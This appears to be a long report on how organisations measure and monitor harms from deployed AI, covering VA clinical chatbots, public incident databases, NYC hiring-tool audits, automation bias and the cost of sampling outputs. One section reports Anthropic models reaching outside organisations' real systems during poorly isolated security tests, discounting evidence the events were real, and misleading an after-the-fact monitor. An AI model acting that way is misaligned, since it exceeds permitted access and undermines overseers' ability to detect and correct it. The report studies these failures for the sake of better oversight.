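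VA staff may use two general chatbots with patient information: VA GPT, which VA built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician pastes in clinical information with an instruction and can copy the answer into the patient's record. The inspector general found no way to measure how widely clinicians did this. VA GPT had nearly 100,000 users in September 2025, according to the military news site Task & Purpose, but that figure covers all kinds of work. Some outlets reported that 15,000 staff used the chatbots. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) notes that this number isn't in the inspector general's report and is probably the sum of the active users of two online discussion sites.

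The best evidence of clinical use came from an app in which staff shared their prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for drafting notes, 17 for summarising a patient's care and six for other purposes. These prompts show that staff were using the tools for clinical notes and teaching one another how. But staff chose what to share, so the figures can't be used to estimate what proportion of all chatbot use was clinical.

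VA's leaders told the inspector general that the chatbots were like search engines and stressed that each user was responsible for the result. They did not class the tools as high-impact. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text, such as a visit note drafted from a transcript.

VA did label Ambient AI Scribe, a dedicated tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact. The scribe therefore came with the required safeguards, including testing before launch and continued monitoring. Most of the clinical prompts that staff had shared did a similar job without any of these safeguards.

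The leaders' view has some merit. One of them pointed out that nobody had built the chatbots as clinical products, and most office work with such tools carries little risk. A VA official also told Nextgov/FCW after the January memo that clinicians used AI only for support and that staff always made the decisions about care. But VA considered the scribe high-impact even though it only drafts notes for a clinician, and patients need an accurate note whichever tool wrote it.

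The inspector general cited a study of AI-written clinical notes that found a hallucination (false or invented content) rate of 1.5%. The researchers considered 44% of those errors major because they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. VA's rates may differ because the study used different prompts, and VA had not measured its own.

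VA staff record medical errors and near misses in the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which VA shares with the Defense Health Agency. It receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspector general searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

If a chatbot leaves an allergy out of a note and a pharmacist notices in time, the pharmacist may correctly report a medication error with no reason to suspect a chatbot. The patient safety centre's lead on AI told the inspector general about a similar problem, in which a manager may classify an event by what happened to the patient and never identify the AI's role. The official called the problem "very tricky" and said, "We don't have the best answer yet."

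VA also could not work backwards from the notes, because it had no way to tell which ones AI had helped to write. In the formula, the chance of a correct label was close to zero, both when staff reported an event and afterwards.

In 2025 the centre asked the Defense Health Agency to add AI to the list of causes, but no formal decision followed. The teams responsible for AI did not involve the centre when they introduced the chatbots for clinical use. The centre's AI lead recalled only one meeting about AI with the health service's digital office.

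VA's leaders said they had prioritised quick access to the chatbots over safeguards they considered impractical. One said the guidance was to avoid unnecessary bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The inspector general accepted that this was consistent with the White House memorandum on federal AI, which directs agencies to remove requirements that hold back innovation. However, the memorandum also requires agencies to manage each risk in proportion to its size, and VA had not established how large the chatbots' risks were.

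The inspector general made three recommendations:

- Review how staff use the chatbots, define which clinical uses are allowed and who oversees them, and plan how to reduce the risks.
- Evaluate whether the chatbots need the safeguards that VA applies to high-impact tools such as the scribe.
- Build the monitoring of AI risks into existing patient safety programmes, and train staff to recognise and report AI-related events.

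The health service agreed with the second and third recommendations, agreed "in principle" with the first, and set April 2027 as the target for all three. After the January memo, it had already given the patient safety centre a seat on an AI subcommittee. The centre also planned to get an AI category into the next update of the reporting system, to look for AI's role when investigating the causes of errors, and to teach staff what to report.

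The new category should help, but only when the person reporting knows that AI was involved. Labelling AI-written text when a clinician saves it would be more reliable, although it would miss chatbot answers that a clinician retypes. The plan also includes penalties for inappropriate use of the chatbots, which could discourage reporting because a clinician who reports an error may have to admit to breaking the rules. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, instead recommends voluntary, blinded reporting of AI-related safety events in guidance that the inspector general cites.

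In July 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General still listed all three recommendations as open. John Bartrum, the under secretary who signed the health service's response, left that month and an acting head took over, according to FedScoop's *VA health secretary quits less than a year into tenure*. VA's chief technology and AI officer had announced his departure in March, according to Bureaucracy Times. In September VA was preparing to expand the scribe gradually after successful pilots (Robles, 2026, *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*). If clinicians switch from the chatbots to the scribe, more AI-written notes will come from a tool that VA monitors.

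### What zero reports can show

Neither of the inspector general's reports describes a patient harmed by a chatbot's mistake. A search of the reporting system found nothing, but it would probably have found nothing even if such mistakes were frequent, so the result is hardly evidence of how common they are. VA also had about 90 high-impact AI uses in operation by April 2026, in addition to the chatbots. It is more likely that the system was failing to record AI's involvement than that none of these tools had ever contributed to an error or a near miss.

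Zero reports can be informative if the organisation knows how often a failure becomes a record. The 3/n limit for a sample without failures then applies, but n is the number of uses multiplied by the chance that a failure ends up as a labelled record:

upper limit on the failure rate = 3 / (uses × chance that a failure becomes a labelled record)

With the insurer's old form, that chance is 50% × 10% × 1%, or 0.05%, so a year with 40,000 valid claims and no recorded AI incidents is compatible with an error rate as high as 15%. With the new form, the chance is 2.5%, and the same year would be compatible with an error rate of up to 0.3%. If the chance is zero, a year without recorded incidents puts no upper limit on the error rate.

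The insurer can estimate the chance that a failure gets reported from the failures it knows about. Suppose its weekly checks have found 40 wrong recommendations, and only two also appear in the incident reports. That suggests about 5% of failures get reported, although with so few cases the true figure could be from 1% to 17%. The insurer can then count how many of the reports mention the assistant. VA can't do the same for its chatbots until it can tell which notes they helped to write.

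### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic also had serious events that nobody had recorded, but unlike VA, it had kept transcripts that it could search afterwards. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic described four cases in which its models had entered outside organisations' real systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, but someone had configured them wrongly.

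| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | The first of the four cases occurs |
| April onwards | The other three occur |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models broke out of a test environment |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic starts a review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and finds three cases |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its testing partner and begins contacting the affected organisations |
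| 30 July | Anthropic publishes the three cases |
| August | Anthropic finds the January case |

The earliest incident went unnoticed for about seven months. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor its testing partner had known about the faulty configuration, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not detected anything either. A count of reported incidents would therefore have been zero before July.

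The first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set of transcripts it should have included. Anthropic came across them while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found the January case among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the four known cases again and no others as severe.

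This is much better evidence than VA's empty search, because Anthropic showed that its method could find the kind of event it was looking for. But four known cases are few, and a method that catches only half of such events would find all four about one time in 16.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July, it described the events as closer to operational failures, in which the models believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had discounted evidence that they were not, and it said it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs. An incident record should therefore keep what happened separate from the initial explanation, and investigators should be able to correct that explanation without erasing it.

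Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the fact. It has since added monitoring that can stop a test in progress and alert a person. It has also strengthened the isolation of high-risk tests and asked outside testers to verify the isolation of their own tests before each evaluation. When Anthropic ran its monitors on the known cases, the new live monitors caught them reliably. Separate monitoring done after the fact would have missed one case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the events weren't real.

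This account of the company's failures comes from the company itself. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and employees. Few deployers could search hundreds of millions of transcripts, but the insurer could search a year of claims if it had kept the logs.

### What public incident databases can tell a deployer

Anthropic began its search because another company had publicly reported an incident. A deployer can look for similar warnings in public databases of harm involving AI. The main ones are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the three, removed duplicates and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026.

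Almost all of these records begin with a news story. Rao and colleagues quote a participant in NIST's workshops who complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". The AI Incident Database also depends on someone submitting the story. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) estimates that only a very small fraction of the incidents reported in the media are submitted, and nearly all of those come from English-language reports.

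News coverage favours sudden, dramatic events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, warns that harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report. The insurer's wrong refusals would also be easy to miss, because each one is a private dispute about a roof and the customer may never learn that AI played a part.

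Companies' own disclosures do little to fill the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 of the incidents to companies that file reports with the US securities regulator. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of these incidents in their filings. For half, they had not disclosed even the general type of risk, either before the event or in their next regular filing. The regulator's rules require companies to disclose what matters to investors, so a company can comply and still leave out harm to other people. Some jurisdictions require reports of serious AI incidents, but these mostly go to authorities, not the public.

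The number of entries is also a poor guide to whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that it depends on how much people use AI, how often AI causes harm and how likely anyone is to report the harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that public interest in AI increases reporting, but failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. It says underreporting is probably the larger effect.

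Mengesha and colleagues tested the AI Incident Database by using it to estimate how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations with US users who sought support. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of such conversations rose far more, from two to between about 10,000 and 110,000. Nine of the 2025 entries describe six individual cases and three safety tests, so most of the increase must come from the other three, which each summarise many cases. One of those three draws on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The increase is therefore better evidence of what became public in 2025 than of how much chatbots had changed.

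The databases are most useful to a deployer as a source of ideas about what can go wrong. Before buying the claims assistant, the insurer could search them for cases involving its supplier, the underlying model and other insurers' claims systems. It could turn each relevant case into a test or an entry in the risk register. A case at another company shows that a failure is possible, and can justify checking for it even if nobody at the insurer has noticed one.

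The insurer can't use the databases to estimate how likely the failure is, although guidance on risk assessment sometimes recommends them for that purpose. The insurer also can't use them to judge which supplier is safer, because a product with ten entries may have more users, or get more press coverage, than a product with none. Mengesha and colleagues treat the recorded harm as a lower limit on the true amount, and recommend giving no estimate when the evidence is too weak even for a rough one.

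They also propose asking about incidents relative to the number of uses. The insurer could ask, "Among valid claims that the assistant assessed, how many did we wrongly refuse this quarter?" If the insurer records 20 wrong refusals in 5,000 valid claims one quarter and 30 in 10,000 the next, the count has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 0.4% to 0.3%. Before concluding that the assistant has improved, the insurer should check that staff and customers are still reporting errors as often as before, by comparing their reports with the errors found in its weekly random sample.

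## Why policies, committees and human review often produce no monitoring

Our insurer can monitor its claims assistant with a random sample of claims, some of a senior handler's time and a spreadsheet. Many organisations with an AI policy, a committee and a responsible officer do no such monitoring. There are four main reasons.

| Explanation | Why nobody measures | What one would expect to find |
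|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | The policy exists to satisfy outsiders, and work carries on as before | Documents in good order, but few records of things outsiders never see |
| Incentives | Measurement costs money now and may turn up something awkward | Less measurement where a bad result brings liability, and bad results kept private |
| Divided authority | The people who see a problem can't act on it, or those who must act can't get the data | Known problems that nobody fixes, and tests that stall for lack of access |
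| Missing skills and standards | Staff don't know what to measure or how | Honest attempts with mistakes in them, and more measurement where there are more analysts |

All four explanations can be true at once, and EY's finding that controls lag behind deployment is consistent with each. More specific evidence from a tax office, a New York law and two surveys suggests that decoupling describes the pattern well, but that incentives and divided authority do more to cause it. Missing skills seem to matter most in small organisations and where the rules don't specify a method.

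### Policies that leave the work unchanged

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt offices, plans and procedures partly because outsiders expect them. These structures bring legitimacy, which attracts money and support, whether or not they improve the work. They often fit the work badly, so organisations keep them separate from what staff do day to day, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Organisations also avoid inspecting the work closely, because that would expose the gap. The theory therefore predicts that organisations will often adopt AI policies without monitoring the systems in use.

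In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished policy–practice decoupling, in which people don't follow the policy, from means–ends decoupling, in which they follow it but it does little for its stated purpose. Suppose the insurer requires handlers to complete a fairness checklist before every refusal. Ticking the boxes without opening the file is policy–practice decoupling. It is means–ends decoupling if handlers answer every question carefully but none of the questions bears on whether the customer's insurance covers the damage.

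The tax office audited by the Australian National Audit Office is an example of policy–practice decoupling. It had not completed most of the ethics assessments that its own framework required, and it had no effective way to check whether staff followed the framework.

The lack of monitoring is harder to explain this way, because the tax office had no policy or procedure on monitoring the models it built, so its staff were not ignoring a rule. A lack of technical skill is not a convincing explanation either, since the office had people who could build 43 models and at least partly validate the recent ones before launch. Some of them could presumably have counted errors afterwards.

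Unclear authority better explains the missing monitoring. The auditors found that the tax office had not always defined who was responsible for its AI models and systems, and that it lacked a sufficient central view of where it used AI. The office did know something was wrong, and had rated two organisation-wide risks concerning data and analytics, including AI, as above the level it was prepared to tolerate.

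The order of events also gives decoupling some support, because the posts and committees that outsiders could see came before the monitoring. The tax office set up a data and analytics committee in September 2024, the month a government policy on responsible AI took effect, and named an accountable official under that policy in November. Monitoring across the organisation was not due until December 2026. But the monitoring project was already under way when the auditors reported, and an organisation acting purely for show would have had little reason to start it.

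The office also accepted the auditors' recommendations, but accepting them takes little effort. A year of monitoring reports would be much better evidence that it had changed.

Auditors can also unintentionally encourage decoupling. The Australian National Audit Office says it is concentrating on governance while it builds the skills to test AI tools more deeply. An organisation that expects auditors to ask about its committees and policies has good reason to work on those first.

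### When a bad result is worse than no result

New York City's Local Law 144 is a good test of the incentives explanation because it makes measurement compulsory but doesn't specify what employers must do about a bad result. Since July 2023, an employer has been allowed to use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

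The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The New York law sets no minimum, so it does not stop an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.5.

An employer that publishes a low ratio therefore complies with the city's law but gives evidence to federal regulators and rejected applicants. Publishing nothing risks a fine of $500 to $1,500 a day. *Null Compliance* (2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more.

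For that study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool's output outweighs every other factor in a decision or overrules a human conclusion. As with the US government's high-impact label, the organisation that would have to do the measuring decides whether it is required. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

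Audits that employers paid for and then withheld are better evidence. *Null Compliance* reports that several auditors had clients who commissioned an audit of a tool covered by the law but declined to post it. Another employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, though it may have stopped using the tool. A lack of skills can't explain an unpublished audit, because the auditor had already done the measuring. A wish to look good to outsiders can't explain it either, unless the result was embarrassing.

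These accounts come from interviews, and nobody knows how many audits employers have withheld. Fear of liability evidently doesn't stop every employer, because many unfavourable results have become public. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. *Null Compliance* had found only nine low ratios among 386, but each audit contains many ratios, so even a small share of low ones can affect a large share of audits.

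Weak enforcement further reduced the risk to employers of not publishing an audit. The city relied on complaints, although applicants can rarely tell whether an employer uses a tool that the law covers. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law firm expects the criticism to increase pressure for tougher enforcement. If many more employers then publish audits while the methods and the supply of auditors stay the same, that would support the explanation that employers had lacked the incentive to publish.

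Our insurer has similar incentives without any such law. The senior handlers' hours come out of this quarter's budget, and every wrong refusal they find means another claim to pay. The checks mainly benefit customers who didn't know they had been treated wrongly. The insurer may save on complaints and lawsuits later, but the manager who pays for the checks may have moved on by then. Participants in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said that suppliers, too, have little reason to build monitoring into a product if customers won't pay extra for it.

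### When the people who know can't act

The New York law places its duties on employers, but suppliers usually hold the data and control the model. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people involved in the audits, most of them auditors. Some described non-disclosure agreements that kept them from the data they needed. One said supplier cooperation was among the biggest obstacles to compliance, and that their team had to press hard for the data. When an audit finds bias, the employer can stop using the tool, but only the supplier can repair it, and the law doesn't require the supplier to do so.

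Authority can be just as unclear within one organisation. One NIST workshop participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" A February 2026 poll of 681 IT audit, security and governance professionals in Europe, run by ISACA, a professional association for those fields, suggests that many organisations could not readily answer this question.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How quickly could your organisation halt an AI system after a security incident? | 59% don't know; 21% say within half an hour |
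| Who would ultimately be accountable if an AI system caused harm? | 20% don't know; 38% say the board or an executive |
| Are you confident that your organisation could investigate and explain a serious AI incident? | 42% are confident, including 11% who are completely confident |
| Do people check what AI systems do? | 40% say people approve most AI actions beforehand; 26% say people review decisions afterwards |

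(The questions are paraphrased.) The answers don't support ISACA's conclusion that in most organisations a faulty system could run unchecked for more than half an hour. Only about 20% of respondents gave an answer other than "don't know" or half an hour or less, and those who don't know how fast their organisation could stop a system may have a colleague who could do it in a minute. ISACA also provides training and credentials in this field, so it benefits if organisations feel unprepared.

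Still, 59% is a high figure for people whose jobs include audit and security. If they don't know how to get a system stopped, an analyst who finds a rising error rate probably won't know either. The poll doesn't show whether unclear authority prevents monitoring or a lack of monitoring leaves authority unclear. An organisation that never measures its systems will seldom discover that one needs stopping, so it may never work out who should stop it.

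Divided authority can also discourage people from measuring. If the insurer's analyst reports a doubled error rate in March and nobody acts on it, she has less reason to draw the sample in April, and her manager might reasonably give her other work. The records would look the same as if the insurer had lacked the skill to monitor, so an auditor should ask how the insurer responded to the last bad result.

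### When nobody has settled how to measure

Participants in the NIST workshops often named missing guidance as an obstacle. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others didn't know what an organisation should do after finding an anomaly, and some described trouble hiring and training qualified staff. One warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could have blind spots and be overconfident. Rao and colleagues don't rank these obstacles against cost or incentives. The participants had also accepted an invitation from a standards agency, so they are likely to think that standards matter.

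The New York audits show more directly what happens without clear methods. The law prescribes the impact ratio, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law's rules leave much of the rest to auditors, including how they access the tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether an auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

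Auditors also calculated the ratio differently. It compares each group with the group the tool selects most often, so it should never exceed 1. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Some tables also contained selection rates that didn't match the numbers of applicants beside them. These problems look more like confusion than concealment, since a ratio above 1 doesn't protect the employer.

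The choice of data is more troubling. Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants' results. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and 16% of the audit reports relied on it. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such an audit can follow the required procedure without measuring how the tool treats real people.

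Even with real applicants, missing information can change the result. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could move each ratio by assuming that every applicant with missing information belonged to the group in question. If the tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

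s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 300 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 300 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 450 / 1,300, or 35%, and the ratio would fall to 0.69. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.15. So an employer that reports 0.9 can't rule out a serious problem.

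By this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed that the missing applicants were distributed among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure was 28%. That is still high for audits that some employers and suppliers presented as proof of fairness.

This is means–ends decoupling, but it doesn't reveal anyone's motives, since a conscientious employer and a cynical one could publish the same pooled audit. Groves and colleagues heard about a client that had no data on applicants' gender and assumed a 50/50 split because that is roughly the split in the US population. Other clients believed their tools couldn't be biased because they didn't collect data on ethnicity or gender. These mistakes were convenient for the clients, but they may have been honest.

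People disagree about whether money and staff are the real constraint. The AAA-ICDR Institute's *The AI Governance Gap* describes a survey of 500 senior legal and executive leaders. Only 6% said that adequate resources were what most separated effective AI governance from ineffective governance, the lowest share for any answer, while 68% said it was collaboration between legal, technical and business teams. The institute, part of the American Arbitration Association, concludes that resources aren't the problem.

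That conclusion goes too far, because all the organisations had revenues of at least $100 million a year and the respondents help to set their budgets. The US hospital survey suggests the opposite for smaller organisations. Independent hospitals were much less likely than those in larger groups to have tested most of their models on local data. A shortage of analysts would lead to that difference, whereas decoupling gives no obvious reason to expect it.

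### Why a person's approval is not a measurement

Having a person approve an AI system's output can prevent harm, but it doesn't produce an error rate, even if the organisation counts every rejection. Many organisations would nevertheless say that they already check their AI systems because a person approves the output. In ISACA's poll, 40% of respondents said that people approved most AI actions beforehand. Leaders of the US veterans' health service made a similar argument when they stressed that each chatbot user was responsible for the result.

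Suppose the assistant recommends 1,000 refusals and handlers overturn 30 of them. The table shows two situations that would produce exactly this log.

| | Careful handlers | Hurried handlers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overturned by handlers | 30 | 30 |
| Recommendations that were actually wrong | 32 | 150 |
| Wrong ones that handlers overturned | 28 | 30 |
| Correct ones that handlers overturned by mistake | 2 | 0 |
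| Wrong refusals that reached customers | 4 | 120 |
| Wrong refusals expected in a recheck of 200 approved ones | about 1 | about 25 |

The share of recommendations that handlers overturn depends on three unknown quantities:

share overturned = error rate × share of errors caught + (1 − error rate) × share of correct recommendations overturned

The log records only the approval rate. A manager who sees that handlers approve 97% of recommendations may conclude that the assistant is right 97% of the time, but with the hurried handlers it is right 85% of the time. To tell the two situations apart, somebody has to recheck a random sample of the approved refusals independently of the first handler's judgment. A sample of 200 would nearly always be enough, because the expected results are so different.

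Human reviewers probably also defer to the algorithm some of the time. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies. It argues that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms look acceptable. A government can then buy a poor tool and defend it by pointing to the official who signs off its output.

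Thomas Dratsch and colleagues later measured the effect in radiology. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), they asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to about 45%.

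Even the best group of radiologists missed more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion. It is therefore hard to assume that a qualified reviewer will catch most errors, and experience is a poor substitute for checking. The radiologists may even have been more careful than usual, because they knew they were in a study. Insurance handlers may behave differently, though, and a claim file often contains clearer evidence than a mammogram.

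Human approval is still useful. In the table, the careful handlers stopped 28 of 32 wrong refusals, and even the hurried ones stopped 30. The insurer should keep this step because it protects customers, but it can't use the approvals to tell whether the assistant or the handlers are getting worse.

### Whether structure leads to measurement

The AAA-ICDR Institute's survey contains some of the best evidence that governance is more than a formality. 87% of the leaders said their organisations had formal AI principles or policies, but only 22% said these worked effectively in practice. Another 56% said the structures were good but inconsistently applied. Results were much better in organisations that used AI extensively.

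| | Limited deployment | Extensive deployment | All organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear process for escalating AI problems | 3% | 63% | 33% |
| Systematic use of lessons learned | 0% | 60% | 28% |
| Very confident of having enough evidence for regulators, auditors or courts | not given | 61% | 22% |

Organisations may start with a policy and develop procedures as they use AI more, as failures force them to decide whom to call and what to record. If so, the gap between policies and monitoring is partly a delay that will shrink with time. But better governance could also make organisations feel safe enough to use more AI, or large budgets could explain both the governance and the AI use. The same person also rated the deployment and the governance, and a leader who is proud of one may well rate the other generously.

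The 3% figure is less serious than it looks, because an organisation with two small pilots may reasonably handle problems case by case. Having an escalation process also doesn't prove that an organisation measures anything. The survey's closest evidence on measurement is that 44% of organisations apply governance protocols to monitoring after deployment, compared with 72% during development and testing. The 44% may include organisations whose protocols produce no figures.

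The two case studies suggest that governance and measurement have no fixed order. At the Australian tax office, the models came first, then the committee and the accountable official, and monitoring last. In New York, compulsory measurement sometimes led to better governance. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that the law had prompted clients to think about responsible AI and to document their systems in one place. Some clients that had shared little data gave full access once the first results indicated a problem. *Null Compliance* reports that one employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere.

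Auditors have a commercial interest in saying that audits change their clients. The last employer may only have avoided the paperwork. Still, these cases suggest that formal requirements sometimes affect the work. A better test would be to follow the same organisations for several years and record when each adopted a policy, first took a measurement and first changed a system because of a result.

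### When oversight gets in the way

Adding more oversight can also cause harm. If a tool would help handlers settle valid claims a week sooner, customers wait longer for their money while a committee reviews the tool. Incident reports never record this delay, so an organisation that counts only the harm AI causes will overlook it. Staff who get tired of waiting may also use chatbots on their own phones, where the insurer can't measure the risks.

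The clearest example from the NIST workshops is one participant's complaint that compliance had become "incredibly burdensome", and that months could pass before an organisation approved a field study or a new employee could start. The rules on research with human subjects already exempted these studies. By this account, the organisation's oversight procedures delayed studies that would have shown how its systems performed. This is only one person's account, so it can't show how common such delays are.

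A long approval process can therefore take up the time of the people who would do the monitoring. If the insurer's only two analysts spend the spring filling in a 60-page assessment of the assistant, they can't grade its recommendations. The insurer could ask for a shorter assessment, release the assistant for 5% of claims and have the analysts check the results every week. Handlers would get the tool sooner, and the committee would have error rates from real claims when it decided whether to use it for more of them.

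A slow check before launch is worth the delay when early mistakes would be severe or hard to reverse. An insurer can reopen a wrongly refused claim and pay it with interest, but it can't recall a letter that has given a customer's new address to a violent former partner.

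## What systematic measurement requires in staff, money and rules

Time that analysts spend on paperwork is time they can't spend grading outputs, so an organisation that wants to measure AI risks has to decide who does each job and how many hours it will pay for. Suppose an insurer smaller than ours uses 40 AI systems, including the same claims assistant.

### Who does what

| Role | Who it could be | Job |
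|---|---|---|
| Inventory owner | Someone in IT or purchasing | Keeps the list of systems, compares it with invoices and network logs, and dates each confirmation |
| System owner | Head of the department that uses the system | Sets the threshold, acts on results and may pause the system |
| Analyst | Someone outside that department | Draws the random sample and calculates the rate |
| Graders | Staff who know the work | Settle the right answer in cases they didn't handle |
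| Checker | Internal audit or an outside reviewer | Regrades some cases and confirms that past breaches led to action |
| Board | The directors | Reads a one-page report every quarter and decides on money and unresolved breaches |

One person can fill several of these roles. The analyst could also keep the inventory, for example. But the system owner shouldn't draw the sample, because errors found in it make her department look bad, and the checker shouldn't regrade her own cases.

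The head of claims, or a duty manager when she is away, may pause the assistant without anyone else's approval. Restarting it should require a fresh sample and the analyst's agreement. This makes stopping easier than restarting, which is sensible if handlers can judge claims from the file for a few days. It is less sensible for a fraud filter, because switching it off lets fraudulent payments through. Systems like this need a fallback, such as the previous version. Switching the assistant off for one morning a year would show how long a pause takes and whether enough handlers can still work without it.

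Graders also make mistakes, so the checker can test them by adding 20 outputs with known errors to a month's sample. If the graders catch 16, they find about 80% of errors, so a measured error rate of 2% suggests a true rate of about 2.5%. The 80% figure is rough because it is based on only 20 outputs (the 95% interval is 58% to 92%), so the checker should combine results from several months.

US bank regulators call this kind of review "effective challenge". According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. An outside consultant may be expert and independent but lack that standing. The insurer can help by letting the checker report directly to the board.

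### A one-page report for the board

The report's main table could look like this:

| | This quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems in the inventory | 40 | 37 |
| Systems whose main harm someone measured on schedule | 31 (78%) | 33 (89%) |
| Systems with an overdue measurement | 5, the longest by 74 days | 2, the longest by 12 days |
| Systems with no measure yet | 4 | 2 |
| Thresholds breached | 3 | 1 |
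| Breaches followed by the agreed action in time | 2 | 1 |
| Systems paused | 1 | 0 |

Below it, the analyst names each exception. One line might read: "Call summaries: threshold breached on 3 June, no action, owner left in May." The directors can name a new owner at the meeting. They can also see that the insurer is adding systems faster than it is measuring them.

An insurer's board might hear that the company has 12 AI policies and has trained 96% of its staff. Neither figure would change if its AI assistant began refusing twice as many valid claims. Training figures may help explain why staff report few near misses, but they can't show whether any system is getting worse.

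A quarter without breaches in the one-page report may only mean that the thresholds are too loose, so the directors should look at one system in full each quarter, including its threshold and some of the graded cases. The report's coverage line must count only measurements of the system's main harm, not outage logs.

### What measuring 40 systems costs

Suppose the insurer reviews 400 outputs a month from every system. At five minutes each, that takes about 33 hours per system and 1,333 hours a month across all systems. If a full-time employee works 150 hours a month, the insurer needs roughly nine people. If an hour of staff time costs $60, the reviews would cost $960,000 a year.

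The insurer could instead review 400 outputs a month for each of the eight riskiest systems and 50 for each of the other 32. This would take about 400 hours a month, the work of fewer than three full-time staff, and cost $288,000 a year. It would save 70%, but the insurer would be much slower to notice problems in the 32 systems.

| | 400 outputs a month | 50 outputs a month |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing at least one 1-in-100 failure | 98% | 39% |
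| Chance of seeing at least one 1-in-1,000 failure | 33% | 5% |
| Upper limit on the failure rate if reviewers find none | 0.75% | 6% |
| Chance of an alarm in the first month after errors double from 2% to 4% | 64% | 14% |
| Average wait for that alarm | Under 2 months | 7 months |

In the last two rows, the alarm threshold is 15 errors in 400 or 4 errors in 50. Each system would then give a false alarm about once every five years, so someone would have to investigate about eight a year across 40 systems.

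The insurer can recover some of what it gave up by adding a follow-up rule. Whenever a sample of 50 contains three or more errors, reviewers grade another 400 outputs from that system and raise the alarm if at least 13 of those are wrong. This cuts the average wait from seven months to about four and makes false alarms rarer. If all 32 systems normally have a 2% error rate, the extra grading takes about 84 hours a month.

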